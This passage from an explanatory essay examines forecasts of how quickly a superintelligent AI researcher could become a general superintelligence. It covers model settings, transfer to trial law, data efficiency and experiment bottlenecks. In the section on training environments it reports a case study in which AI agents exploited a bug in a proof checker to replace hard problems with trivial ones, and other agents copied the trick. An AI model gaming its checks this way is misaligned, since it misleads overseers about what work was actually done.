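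The change has a particularly large effect on the last step, from SIAR to ASI, because it comes at the end of the sequence. For a rough calculation, suppose taste is the only driver and the last step still covers three of the units described above, as in the AI 2027 estimate. Each unit multiplies taste by 3.7, which is almost two doublings. With a *b* of 0.7, each unit takes about half as long as the one before, and the last step takes less than a third as long as the step from SAR to SIAR. With a *b* of 1.2, each unit takes about 40% longer than the one before, and the last step takes nearly four times as long as the step before it.

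The full simulation's results are less pessimistic than this because it also includes some gains from coding and a growing supply of chips, which the old estimate left out. Even though taste alone usually fails to sustain acceleration, the simulation gives a 38% chance that the whole transition from superhuman coder to ASI is as fast as the old median. (The share of simulations with accelerating taste is also 38%, by coincidence.) In other runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and the company needs more computing power to reach ASI.

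Growth in chips also makes the length of takeoff depend on when it starts. A reader noticed that changing an assumption about coding progress, which should only affect the first milestone, also changed the time from automated coder to ASI. The forecasters tested this by delaying the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two ways. Both times, ASI followed four years and two months later. They concluded that a later takeoff is slower mainly because the company's chip supply is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated so many chips before anyone found the methods that made it possible.

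### The taste slope

The most important setting for takeoff is the slope in the first step of the conversion, which determines how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. There was hardly any direct evidence for it. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had really studied the question, at least in public. The modellers instead measured how fast AI moved from the bottom of the human range to the top in other abilities it has already mastered. They assumed that research taste would behave similarly, and that the same slope would continue beyond the best human.

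Lifland's median for the slope was 2.1 and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. In a 2026 reply published by AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that this difference is the biggest source of their disagreement about takeoff. Changing the slope alone to his value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from automated coder to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. This is because, with *β* and the other December values unchanged, the formula gives accelerating progress only when the slope is above about 2.7, and only Kokotajlo's median is that high.

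The forecasters raised some of their estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, after seeing an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans on research tasks whose answers can be checked. Lifland raised his slope to 2.3 and his ratio between the top and median researcher from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, chose higher values for both. The last column of the table is only approximate, because it is calculated from each pair of values using the December formula with *β* unchanged.

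| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Each doubling of research speed, from taste alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | About 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | About 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | About 11% shorter |

All of these values are much closer to the dividing line than AI 2027's 30%. Small differences in the slope determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, but none of these medians produces the rapid acceleration of the original estimate.

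### Data

The simulation has no separate limit on data. Lifland says it implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, so if algorithms improve twice as fast, the supply of useful data does too. This simplification is reasonable for programming, where a company can generate new problems and check the answers automatically, but much less convincing for a field where the data come from patients or field trials.

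Lifland adjusts for this by judgment. In December 2025, he moved his median date for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks. He guessed that modelling data properly would delay the milestone "a bit", at least where companies can't rely fully on synthetic data. The mid-2026 update repeats this reasoning.

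That adjustment applies to the date when AI automates coding. For the period afterwards, which includes the last step, Lifland's main adjustments go in the other direction. He raised the chance of getting from automated coder to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, because AI would also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, and companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown obstacles would tend to slow takeoff, but considers these other effects stronger. They make more computing power available, and a richer automated economy might also collect data faster, but they don't directly explain how an AI researcher would learn medicine.

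Kokotajlo considers poor data efficiency and the inability to keep learning on the job the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He would not be that surprised if progress so far on data efficiency had covered only a small part of the distance to human level, but he expects automated researchers to make breakthroughs on such problems soon after research speeds up. An AI that needed only a few examples could learn much more from existing medical records, which would partly justify treating data as a by-product of better algorithms.

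### How long the last step takes now

AI Futures Project's headline forecasts give dates for the automated coder, TED-AI and ASI, but not for the SIAR, so an updated equivalent of the old two-month median has to be estimated from the milestones on either side. In the AXRP interview, recorded before its August 2026 release, Lifland gave medians of about 1.25 years from automated coder to TED-AI and two years from automated coder to ASI. His 80th percentile for automated coder to ASI was about ten years.

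The difference between the two medians suggests roughly nine months from TED-AI to ASI. If the SIAR arrives before TED-AI, as in the forecasters' list, the last step, from SIAR to ASI, would take longer. This inference is loose, because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median time between the two events. Lifland's median years were 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for ASI. The first two are three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years, because the distributions have long tails.

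These figures also depend heavily on judgment. With Lifland's December settings, the simulation's median time from automated coder to ASI was about five years, according to the summary in the comments. Lifland's own median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular settings.

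Halstead made his adjustments explicit in the mid-2026 update. To allow for unknown delays, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between automated coder and TED-AI. To allow for faster chip production, he gave most simulations a maximum length of two, five or ten years. He added the minimum because the group had overlooked training time until recently, and he suspects there are other delays of the same kind.

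AI Futures Project describes its newer scenario, AI 2040, as setting out five plans. The year in the title is not a new forecast for superintelligence. AI 2027 was a prediction, but before AI 2040 came out, Lifland told AXRP that the next scenario would be at least partly a recommendation, with the US government acting as the group hopes it would. Since mid-2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments might impose before or during the last step.

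## Arguments over whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

AI Futures Project assumes in both of its calculations that an AI that far exceeds the best human researchers is already most of the way to exceeding everyone at everything. Four arguments support this assumption. Research skill may be largely general skill. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) may be able to build training for whatever skills it lacks. It may also be able to invent ways to learn from far less data. Finally, its many copies may be able to share what each learns. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

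Trial law is a good test case because lawyers have left enormous written records, but whether they win depends on how a few people in a room react. Suppose an SIAR has read all the published law but has never handled a case. To count as superhuman, it must become far better than the best trial lawyer.

| What a trial lawyer does | What records offer | What simulation offers | What only practice offers |
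|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the law | Statutes, rulings and commentary | Little more | The unwritten habits of particular judges |
| Finds weak points in the evidence | Filings, transcripts and expert reports | Exercises with planted contradictions | Little more |
| Cross-examines witnesses | The words spoken, but seldom the tone or timing | Rehearsal against models playing witnesses | How frightened or hostile people really behave |
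| Persuades jurors | Verdicts, but not what jurors said in private | Trials before simulated juries | Which arguments move real jurors |
| Negotiates settlements | Court filings, but few of the private offers | Bargaining against copies of itself | How real clients and opponents act under pressure |

### From AI research to other fields in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similar scenario in 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. It appears in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that AI could match or surpass the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. In his scenario, companies then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed, and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expects AI vastly smarter than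 people by the end of the decade.

He argues that companies need to automate "just AI research", not everything. He grants that biology may need laboratory work and that robotics is hard. But an AI researcher reads papers, thinks of ideas, tests them on a computer and interprets the results, so difficulties in other fields can't stop the feedback loop from starting. This leaves open how the AI masters those fields once the loop has run.

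Aschenbrenner answers that automated AI researchers will first remove whatever limitations kept AI from doing other cognitive work, then solve robotics, speed up science and technology, and set off an industrial explosion. He covers the first of these, which is the step from SIAR to general superintelligence, in two sentences. He can be brief because his automated researchers resemble remote workers as intelligent as the smartest humans, so they start with most of the breadth that an SIAR might lack. He does expect their abilities to be uneven. He allows a year or two for the hardest tenth of an AI researcher's job, but gives no comparable estimate for the hardest tenth of a lawyer's job.

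He thinks robot hardware is well on the way to being solved and that the remaining problem is mostly machine learning. No internet-sized collection of robot movements exists, so researchers would start with models that already understand text and images, then train them further with synthetic data, simulation and trial and error. Physical testing and producing the first robots might add a few years.

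Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, disagrees in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to learn most new fields at the pace of robotics, which he calls "a slow grind". He thinks robotics is hard more because of the environment than the learning. Different machines need different kinds of action, and their behaviour drifts, so a model needs constant retraining just to maintain its performance. The comparison is weaker for law, because judges, statutes and public attitudes change slowly and lawyers work only with language.

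Aschenbrenner also expects that regulation might require lawyers and doctors to be human even after AI has become much better at their jobs. This would mainly delay the economic effects of AI. But an AI that is barred from practicing law can't learn from trying cases, so regulation could also slow the final step to general superintelligence in professions that people learn by practice.

### Research skill as general skill

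One premise of this argument is that an outstanding researcher's ability consists mostly of habits that work in any field, such as planning a long project, noticing when it has stalled and deciding which evidence to trust. The other is that professions differ mainly in knowledge, which an AI can get by reading. Kokotajlo and Lifland outline the idea for a smaller step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. They suggest that a great engineer and a great scientist may differ in what they know and understand but share general heuristics for making plans and getting unstuck.

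They give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, for this or any other reason. That estimate is cautious, since the two jobs are in the same company and use the same code. Their half jump for generality likewise assumes that some skills won't transfer.

An SIAR that can find the flaw in a rival's experiment can probably find the contradiction in an expert witness's report, but it may not know when to stop questioning a witness after a damaging admission. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human experts and describes expertise as developing correct mental representations of a field's objects and ideas. If AI expertise works the same way, understanding in detail how training runs go wrong will not help the AI much with a jury, and it would need something like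 a lawyer's experience to learn what a lawyer understands.

Lambert doubts that recent models' progress across many fields shows much general skill. He writes that companies treat new benchmarks as training goals and pay thousands to millions of dollars for data that look practically identical to the test questions. In his view, scores rise in many fields because researchers work on those fields. He accepts that transfer sometimes happens. His own team found that a small set of synthetic data on following instructions also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, but he calls this a lucky find that others could not pursue systematically.

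In 2025, Lambert doubted that training models on known tasks would give them scientific insight, and he pointed to the lack of AI discoveries. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI has since produced, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Current training methods can evidently lead to discoveries, which weakens this part of Lambert's case. But mathematics is a poor guide to how far skills carry into law, because a computer can check a proof but not a closing speech. Training experiments can measure transfer more directly.

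### Building training environments for missing skills

The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out in a 2019 report on automated research that developing an ability differs from having it, so even an SIAR with no talent for law might build a system that has that talent. The argument works only if the company knows which skills are missing, somebody can write exercises that reward those skills and not a superficial imitation of them, and the AI can do this work quickly.

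Speed is the easiest of these to accept. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human engineers would need one to four years to build and test the environments that turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher, assuming that training in them takes no extra computing power. An SIAR, working 250 times as fast, would finish four years of this work in about six days.

Their suggested exercises include replicating a paper, predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and picking the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only knowledge from before that period. The last exercise has a close counterpart in law. A company could give the AI everything filed in a case before the verdict and ask it to predict the verdict and the damages. Court archives hold many suitable cases.

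But a lawyer has to win verdicts as well as predict them. To learn how to win, the AI must try things the real lawyers didn't and see what happens, and the archive records only one outcome for each case. The AI could practice in simulated trials instead, with other models as the witnesses, judge and jurors, but it would then learn whatever persuades those models. If the simulated jurors give more weight to logical consistency than real jurors do, the AI will become very good at persuading them without becoming as good at persuading real ones.

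Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the evaluation problem. Developers need fast, detailed measures of success that still work above human level, where they can't compare the AI's answer with an expert's. Without such measures, progress stalls or the AI learns to exploit flaws in the measure it is given. In a case study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some reported the cheating and staged a boycott. A simulated jury would probably have many more such flaws than a proof checker.

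Feedback is faster and clearer in AI research than in law or diplomacy. A team can train a small model overnight and measure its errors on text that wasn't in its training data. A lawsuit can take years, and its result depends heavily on the facts of the case. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a lawyer who wins 65% of cases from one who wins 60% would take about 1,500 comparable trials for each lawyer. Skill at diplomacy is even harder to measure, because nobody can rerun a peace conference with a different negotiator.

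Genewein and colleagues suggest some remedies. AI could generate tests through contests between opposing systems or loops in which one system sets problems and another solves them. It could also make human feedback faster and easier to give. Developers could instead set open-ended goals that require general intelligence, such as scientific progress, though feedback on such goals is sparse and slow. Genewein and colleagues still consider a practical test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

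Copies of the AI could practice trial law by arguing both sides of cases against each other indefinitely. But a jury decides who wins a trial, unlike in Go, where the rules determine the winner, so the training would only be as good as the model of the jury. A company could correct that model by paying real people to sit on mock juries, as law firms already do. It could run thousands of these sessions at once and have the results in days. This would probably solve much of the problem for persuasion, where people react quickly, but it would do little for political strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

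How serious the evaluation problem is also depends on how measurable AI research is. Lambert describes research as messy work in which people poke around in data, build intuitions and gamble on large training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it is hard to get reliable answers to train on, and say this could be "a huge conceptual blocker". But as one reader replied to Lambert, a superhuman AI researcher by definition does the messy parts better than people too. If those parts are essential, the SIAR will be harder to build, but its developers will have learned how to train AI on work that, like law, nobody can score quickly. If AI research is mostly measurable, the SIAR will come sooner but will be weaker evidence that AI can master law.

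The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects to teaching AI models skills one at a time. He describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel, and he thinks this would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. He argues that a fixed set of skills can't automate even one job, because workers make a hundred judgments a day that depend on context they have picked up on the job, and these judgments differ between people and from one day to the next.

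Rich Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in AI, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an AI has to keep updating its understanding of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Kokotajlo and Lifland have in mind environments that teach general skills, so their argument doesn't require an environment for every situation. Genewein and colleagues cite the example of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks involving several agents. The rules of those tasks were far simpler than those of a lawsuit, so the example is better evidence for the method than for a short final step to general superintelligence.

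### Learning from less data

Patel's objection would be much weaker if AI could learn on the job as people do. People can become lawyers without reading trillions of words, and Aschenbrenner infers from this that current algorithms are many orders of magnitude less data-efficient than they could be. This argument supports a shorter last step only if the human advantage comes from a way of learning that researchers can discover, rather than mainly from knowledge that evolution built into the brain. The available records must also contain the information the AI needs.

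Kokotajlo and Lifland consider data efficiency one of the barriers that might separate a superhuman coder from a superhuman researcher. They cite the progress in game-playing AI over about a decade, from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. They estimate that human researchers would need 2 to 15 years to overcome a barrier of this kind. If AI research requires learning from few examples, an SIAR already has this ability when the last step begins. Otherwise, the SIAR would have to invent the method. At 250 times human speed, this would take three days to three weeks, plus the time to train a new model.

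This is the best of the four arguments for a short step because it requires only that AI researchers can solve the problem of learning, not that law is similar to AI research.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Even so, he expects superintelligence to be a fast learner. Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, reports that Sutskever compares it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", with an enormous capacity for growth but no full library of knowledge. If Sutskever is right, a company would have a system that could learn a profession such as law before it had one that knew the profession, and the last step would be to teach the system.

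How quickly an AI researcher can learn another field depends on whether it can learn from its own practice. Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares today's models to a line of saxophone students. Each student tries to play once, writes notes for the next and leaves, and in his view no number of notes can replace practice. Similarly, a note may tell a lawyer that a pause before the last question of a cross-examination worked, but the lawyer gets the timing right only after many attempts.

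*Prosaic Continual Learning* is more optimistic about notes, predicting that better memory and better use of long documents will make a rough form of learning on the job quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the same division among prominent figures. Patel and Sutskever regard the problem as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounds more hopeful. The dispute matters more for when an SIAR will arrive than for how long the last step will take, because an SIAR would be far better than current researchers at inventing the missing method.

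Even an AI that learns perfectly from written records would miss what nobody wrote down. In law, for example, jurors deliberate in private, and most settlement talks leave no public record. An AI could infer a good deal from verdicts across thousands of cases, and its company could pay former jurors for interviews where the law allows. These methods could probably fill the gaps in the legal record within months, but filling gaps in medicine and chemistry may take physical experiments.

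Genewein and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about learning from records, a problem they call the abstraction barrier. Current AI learns mostly from human text, in which people have already turned their experience into concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that experiences physical reality and connects it to symbols. If so, AI might become superhuman in speed and memory without going beyond the concepts it got from people.

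They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

The intuition is plausible, but the model in the example would lack the necessary observations as well as the concepts. No human in 1650 could have reached general relativity either, because nobody had yet measured the speed of light or noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that the theory explains. A fairer test would be whether the model could derive Newton's laws from the results of Kepler and Galileo, as Newton did.

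Genewein and colleagues also give two replies to their own objection. Even if each AI system stalled near human level, many fast systems working together could far exceed it. Developers might also overcome the barrier with systems that form concepts from raw sensor data by interacting with the world, though checking those concepts could limit progress to the speed of physical experiments.

The abstraction barrier should hardly matter for reaching expert level in law, because motive, doubt and persuasion are human concepts that people have written about at length. It might matter for surpassing the best lawyers, if that requires ideas about persuasion that no lawyer has had. AlphaGo found moves that Aschenbrenner thinks no human would have come up with, but it could learn what worked from winning and losing games. Law lacks such clear feedback, so the abstraction barrier there is largely the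 evaluation problem. The barrier is a more serious objection in physics and biology, which a general superintelligence must also master.

### Learning in many copies

A human lawyer learns from one career, whereas an AI could work on thousands of cases at once and combine the lessons in a single model. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to gain billions of human-equivalent years of experience within weeks. Patel is sceptical of current training methods, but in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he says people underestimate true AGI because they don't imagine billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

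The argument assumes that developers can merge lessons without damaging the model's existing knowledge. Lambert says nobody has yet worked out how to add abilities to models while people are using them, but he is confident the industry will.

It also assumes that the copies encounter different things. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably see nothing important that the others had missed. A reader replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, which an AI must handle to replace a worker rather than assist one. Diminishing returns are no obstacle to a short last step if a job has few rare situations, because a few thousand copies can learn it, but for a job with many, the company will need many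 more copies, each with real work to learn from.

The pace of the courts would limit how much an AI could learn from real legal work. With permission, copies of the AI could follow thousands of lawsuits, listen to depositions by video and advise the lawyers. But few of those lawsuits would go from filing to verdict within the three months that AI Futures Project's definition allows, so the AI would see every stage of a lawsuit thousands of times but few cases from start to finish. For most purposes that may be enough. Diplomacy would be harder to learn this way, because only a few major peace negotiations take place at a time, and the parties may not let an AI listen.

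Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. If a model misjudges nervous witnesses, ten thousand copies of it are likely to reach the same wrong conclusion. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations to parallel work and to diversity from specialisation. Today's groups of AI agents often benefit only from parallel work, and nobody knows how far copies of one model can match the benefits of diversity.

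Running more copies of an AI does not necessarily produce a better lawyer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that recent growth models often track how efficiently AI uses computing power. He argues that these models describe an explosion of labour, not strictly one of intelligence, though he adds that AI researchers could work on intelligence as well. A million average lawyers could prepare a case more thoroughly than any firm in history, but they might still lose it to one brilliant advocate, because only one of them at a time can question a witness.

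### Whether other fields come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the order of events that all four arguments assume. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research requires a very broad set of abilities, and that AI will have to run long projects, coordinate with people and operate complicated software before it can fully replace researchers. They expect AI to have automated a large share of more routine jobs by then.

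Erdil and Barnett illustrate this with medical scientists. An American occupational survey lists 14 tasks for the job. They judged that only six of these need abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and planning studies of disease. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and they report that much of the work involves physical manipulation or complex use of computers.

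If they are right, an AI that surpassed every human at AI research would already be competent in most other professions. AI assistants would have worked in law firms for years, for example, before the superintelligent AI researcher existed. The last step would then be short or absent, but the world would reach it later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil forecast that it would take about 30 years for AI to be able to do all remote work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett's forecast as 10 to 15 years until AI drives substantial economic growth, compared with 30 to 35 or more for Erdil. It attributes the gap to disagreement over whether the ability to act independently is much harder to build than specialised intelligence.

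Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI research requires broad abilities, and that these would transfer to other fields. But they expect companies to automate AI research early, because companies have strong incentives to do so, the data is easy to get, and the work requires mainly cognitive skills. They add that coding has been among the jobs most susceptible to automation so far.

The medical example is a weak guide to AI research because AI research does not require microscopes. Progress in software also supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view. According to Genewein and colleagues, by 2026 AI had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. This takes much of the persistence over long projects that Erdil and Barnett expected to come late, yet AI has not automated most ordinary jobs. But translating a program is still a coding task, and Erdil and Barnett's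 claim is about the full job of a researcher.

The reply still creates a difficulty for a forecast that AI research will be automated early and that the step from there to general superintelligence will be short. The more AI research depends on plentiful data and quick feedback, the easier it is to automate early, but success is then weaker evidence of ability in law, where data is scarcer and feedback slower. If the research depends more on broad judgment, more of that judgment will carry over to law, but companies will probably take longer to automate the research. Both parts of the forecast could still be true if AI acquires general skills, such as planning and learning from few examples, mainly by practising on code.

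Erdil and Barnett's objection is therefore mostly about dates. Someone could accept it, reject 2027 as the year of the SIAR, and still expect the last step to take a month. But broad automation only requires AI to be good enough to replace workers. An AI that had worked in law firms for years would still have to improve from a competent lawyer to one far better than any in history, and the order of automation doesn't determine how long that would take.

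## Arguments and growth models on whether experiments set the pace

An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for a slow experiment to finish. How long the last step takes, from superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to general superintelligence (ASI), therefore depends on how much of that time goes to waiting. The AI 2027 estimate fits 95 years of human research into about two months, which leaves very little time for slow experiments.

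### Thinking and experimenting

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, invented the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he considers a scenario popular among people who expected a technological singularity. A smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet, works out protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it has proteins that assemble themselves into the first piece of a new nanotechnology.

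Kelly himself thinks "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. An AI could simulate a cell, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, at the pace of real cells. Kelly still expects AI to accelerate science and to ask questions no human would ask.

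Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligent AI, made the opposing case in the same year through a story, which LessWrong later reran as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*. In the story, humans stand for an AI. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and people realise that the flickers form a picture, which is complete after about four million of them. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then, physicists have worked out that the first may show objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second lets them start working out its laws of motion. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humanity eventually tricks one of them into mixing some vials, which produce tiny machines that humanity controls. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is only three days for the aliens.

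Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. The amount anyone can learn from data is limited, but people fall far short of that limit. One yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. If a billion theories were equally plausible, an ideal reasoner would need about 30 such observations to find the right one, while a reasoner who ruled out only 1% of the remaining theories each time would need about 2,060.

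In this example, better reasoning cuts the data needed almost seventyfold. Kelly's argument is therefore weak where scientists have plenty of data but understand it poorly. But even the ideal reasoner needs 30 relevant observations. Yudkowsky accepts that data uncorrelated with a quantity give no information about it. A video of a falling apple contains a lot of information about gravity but almost none about how a tumour will respond to a drug.

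The story also gives the humans extreme advantages. They think about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens, compared with the thirtyfold speed in AI 2027's definitions. They also learn a lot from experiments the aliens have already done and published, but they still need somebody in the aliens' world to mix the vials.

### What becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful

Dario Amodei took a position between these two in an October 2024 essay. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to other economic inputs. For example, an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks which other inputs would limit progress in the same way if intelligence were abundant.

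He names five limiting factors, which the online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* illustrates. Experiments take real time. Some problems need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict well. People may resist a change, or the process may be impossible to run without them. And the laws of physics set limits that intelligence can't remove.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. AI for Less Suffering quotes him as saying it could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He imagines an AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments, rather than one that only analyses data.

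Amodei's tenfold figure is far below the multipliers of 250 to 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume during the last step, although his is about discoveries in biology and theirs are about AI software. Their calculation allows 17 to 38 years of human work for becoming superhuman in every other field, depending on when in the last step the company does it. At ten times human speed, that work would take 1.7 to 3.8 years instead of two or three weeks.

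In a 2025 guide to their views in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that self-improving AI will not lead to superintelligence. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the AI, so a better technical design can't overcome them.

In his slides, Narayanan describes speed limits at four stages. Researchers tend to crowd into the same few ideas, which slows the invention of new methods. Products take longer than methods because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. Early users then need time to learn, and safety concerns hold them back. Finally, organisations have to restructure their work and governments have to change laws. He expects the transformative effects of AI to take decades.

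Narayanan's most relevant argument for the last step appears in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR. He says AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so "within real organizations doing real tasks". A company has to wait for the unusual cases to occur, and customers may not want to suffer the mistakes. Narayanan also thinks the harm done by errors explains why AI agents do better at some jobs than others. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes someone's time, while a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes their money. AI is likely to get the least real practice at jobs where its mistakes do the most harm.

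### How a small delay changes the estimate

Computer scientists call the general problem Amdahl's law. If only part of a job is sped up, the rest limits the total gain. For example, if a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast.

The AI 2027 estimate makes it easy to see how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of the 95 human-only years that AI can't speed up at all. The rest takes its share of the 0.16 years in the published estimate, so the last step takes, in years:

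*T* = 0.16 × (1 − *f*) + 95 × *f*

The last step takes 1.1 years if *f* is 1% and 4.9 years if it is 5%. A delay of two months, less than 0.2% of the 95 years, would double the original estimate. These figures are an illustration, not the forecasters' own result. The multipliers already account for the time AI experiments take on the company's chips, so *f* should include only work they don't cover, such as growing cells or following patients.

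Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the usual form of this objection. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but runs them no faster than people do. If running experiments takes half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the AI to doubling the speed of research. But if each experiment the AI chooses is worth ten ordinary ones, the project needs only a tenth as many. Choosing experiments that are *N* times as valuable speeds up progress *N* times, however long each one takes.

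This reply can be added to the calculation. If each slow experiment teaches the AI as much as *q* human-chosen experiments, the slow part shrinks by a factor of *q*:

*T* = 0.16 × (1 − *f*) + 95 × *f*/*q*

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Same experiments as humans (*q* = 1) | Ten times as informative (*q* = 10) | A hundred times as informative (*q* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |
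| 1% | 1.1 years | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5% | 4.9 years | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 20% | 19 years | 2 years | 4 months |

The forecasters estimate that an SIAR learns roughly ten times as much from an AI experiment as the best human researcher does. With that advantage, the last step takes well under a year even with a share of 5%. The reply is therefore strong for any field where progress consists of many experiments, most of which a better scientist could skip.

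Choosing experiments better helps much less when the delay comes from one long experiment. A chemist who needs the result of a two-year corrosion test can't get it sooner by choosing tests more cleverly, unless a faster test would answer the same question. The reply also depends on good judgment in the relevant field. An SIAR with no experience of chemistry might not choose chemical experiments ten times as well as a chemist. It would have to gain that skill during the last step, partly from the slow experiments.

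### Whether a fixed supply of chips sets a ceiling

Experiments also limit AI research itself, since they use computing power and the company has only so many chips. Economists have a standard formula for work that requires two inputs, such as labour and machinery, when each can only partly replace the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, applies it to AI research:

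*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here, *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for research, and *L* is the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do. The weight *α* sets the relative importance of *K* and *L*, and *ρ* measures how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, a shortage of either input limits the speed of progress, however plentiful the other is.

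Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit. Because *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to 0.5^(1/*ρ*). With Forethought's example value of *ρ* = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Unlimited thinking would therefore make progress at most about 30 times as fast as it is today.

Economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to the note. The last column below is a rough calculation of how long the 95 human-only years would take if research ran at the multipliers in AI 2027 until it reached the ceiling.

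| Value of *ρ* | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today | Resulting length of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 times | 24 years |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 17 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3 years |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 11 months |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 months |
| 0 | No limit | 2 months |

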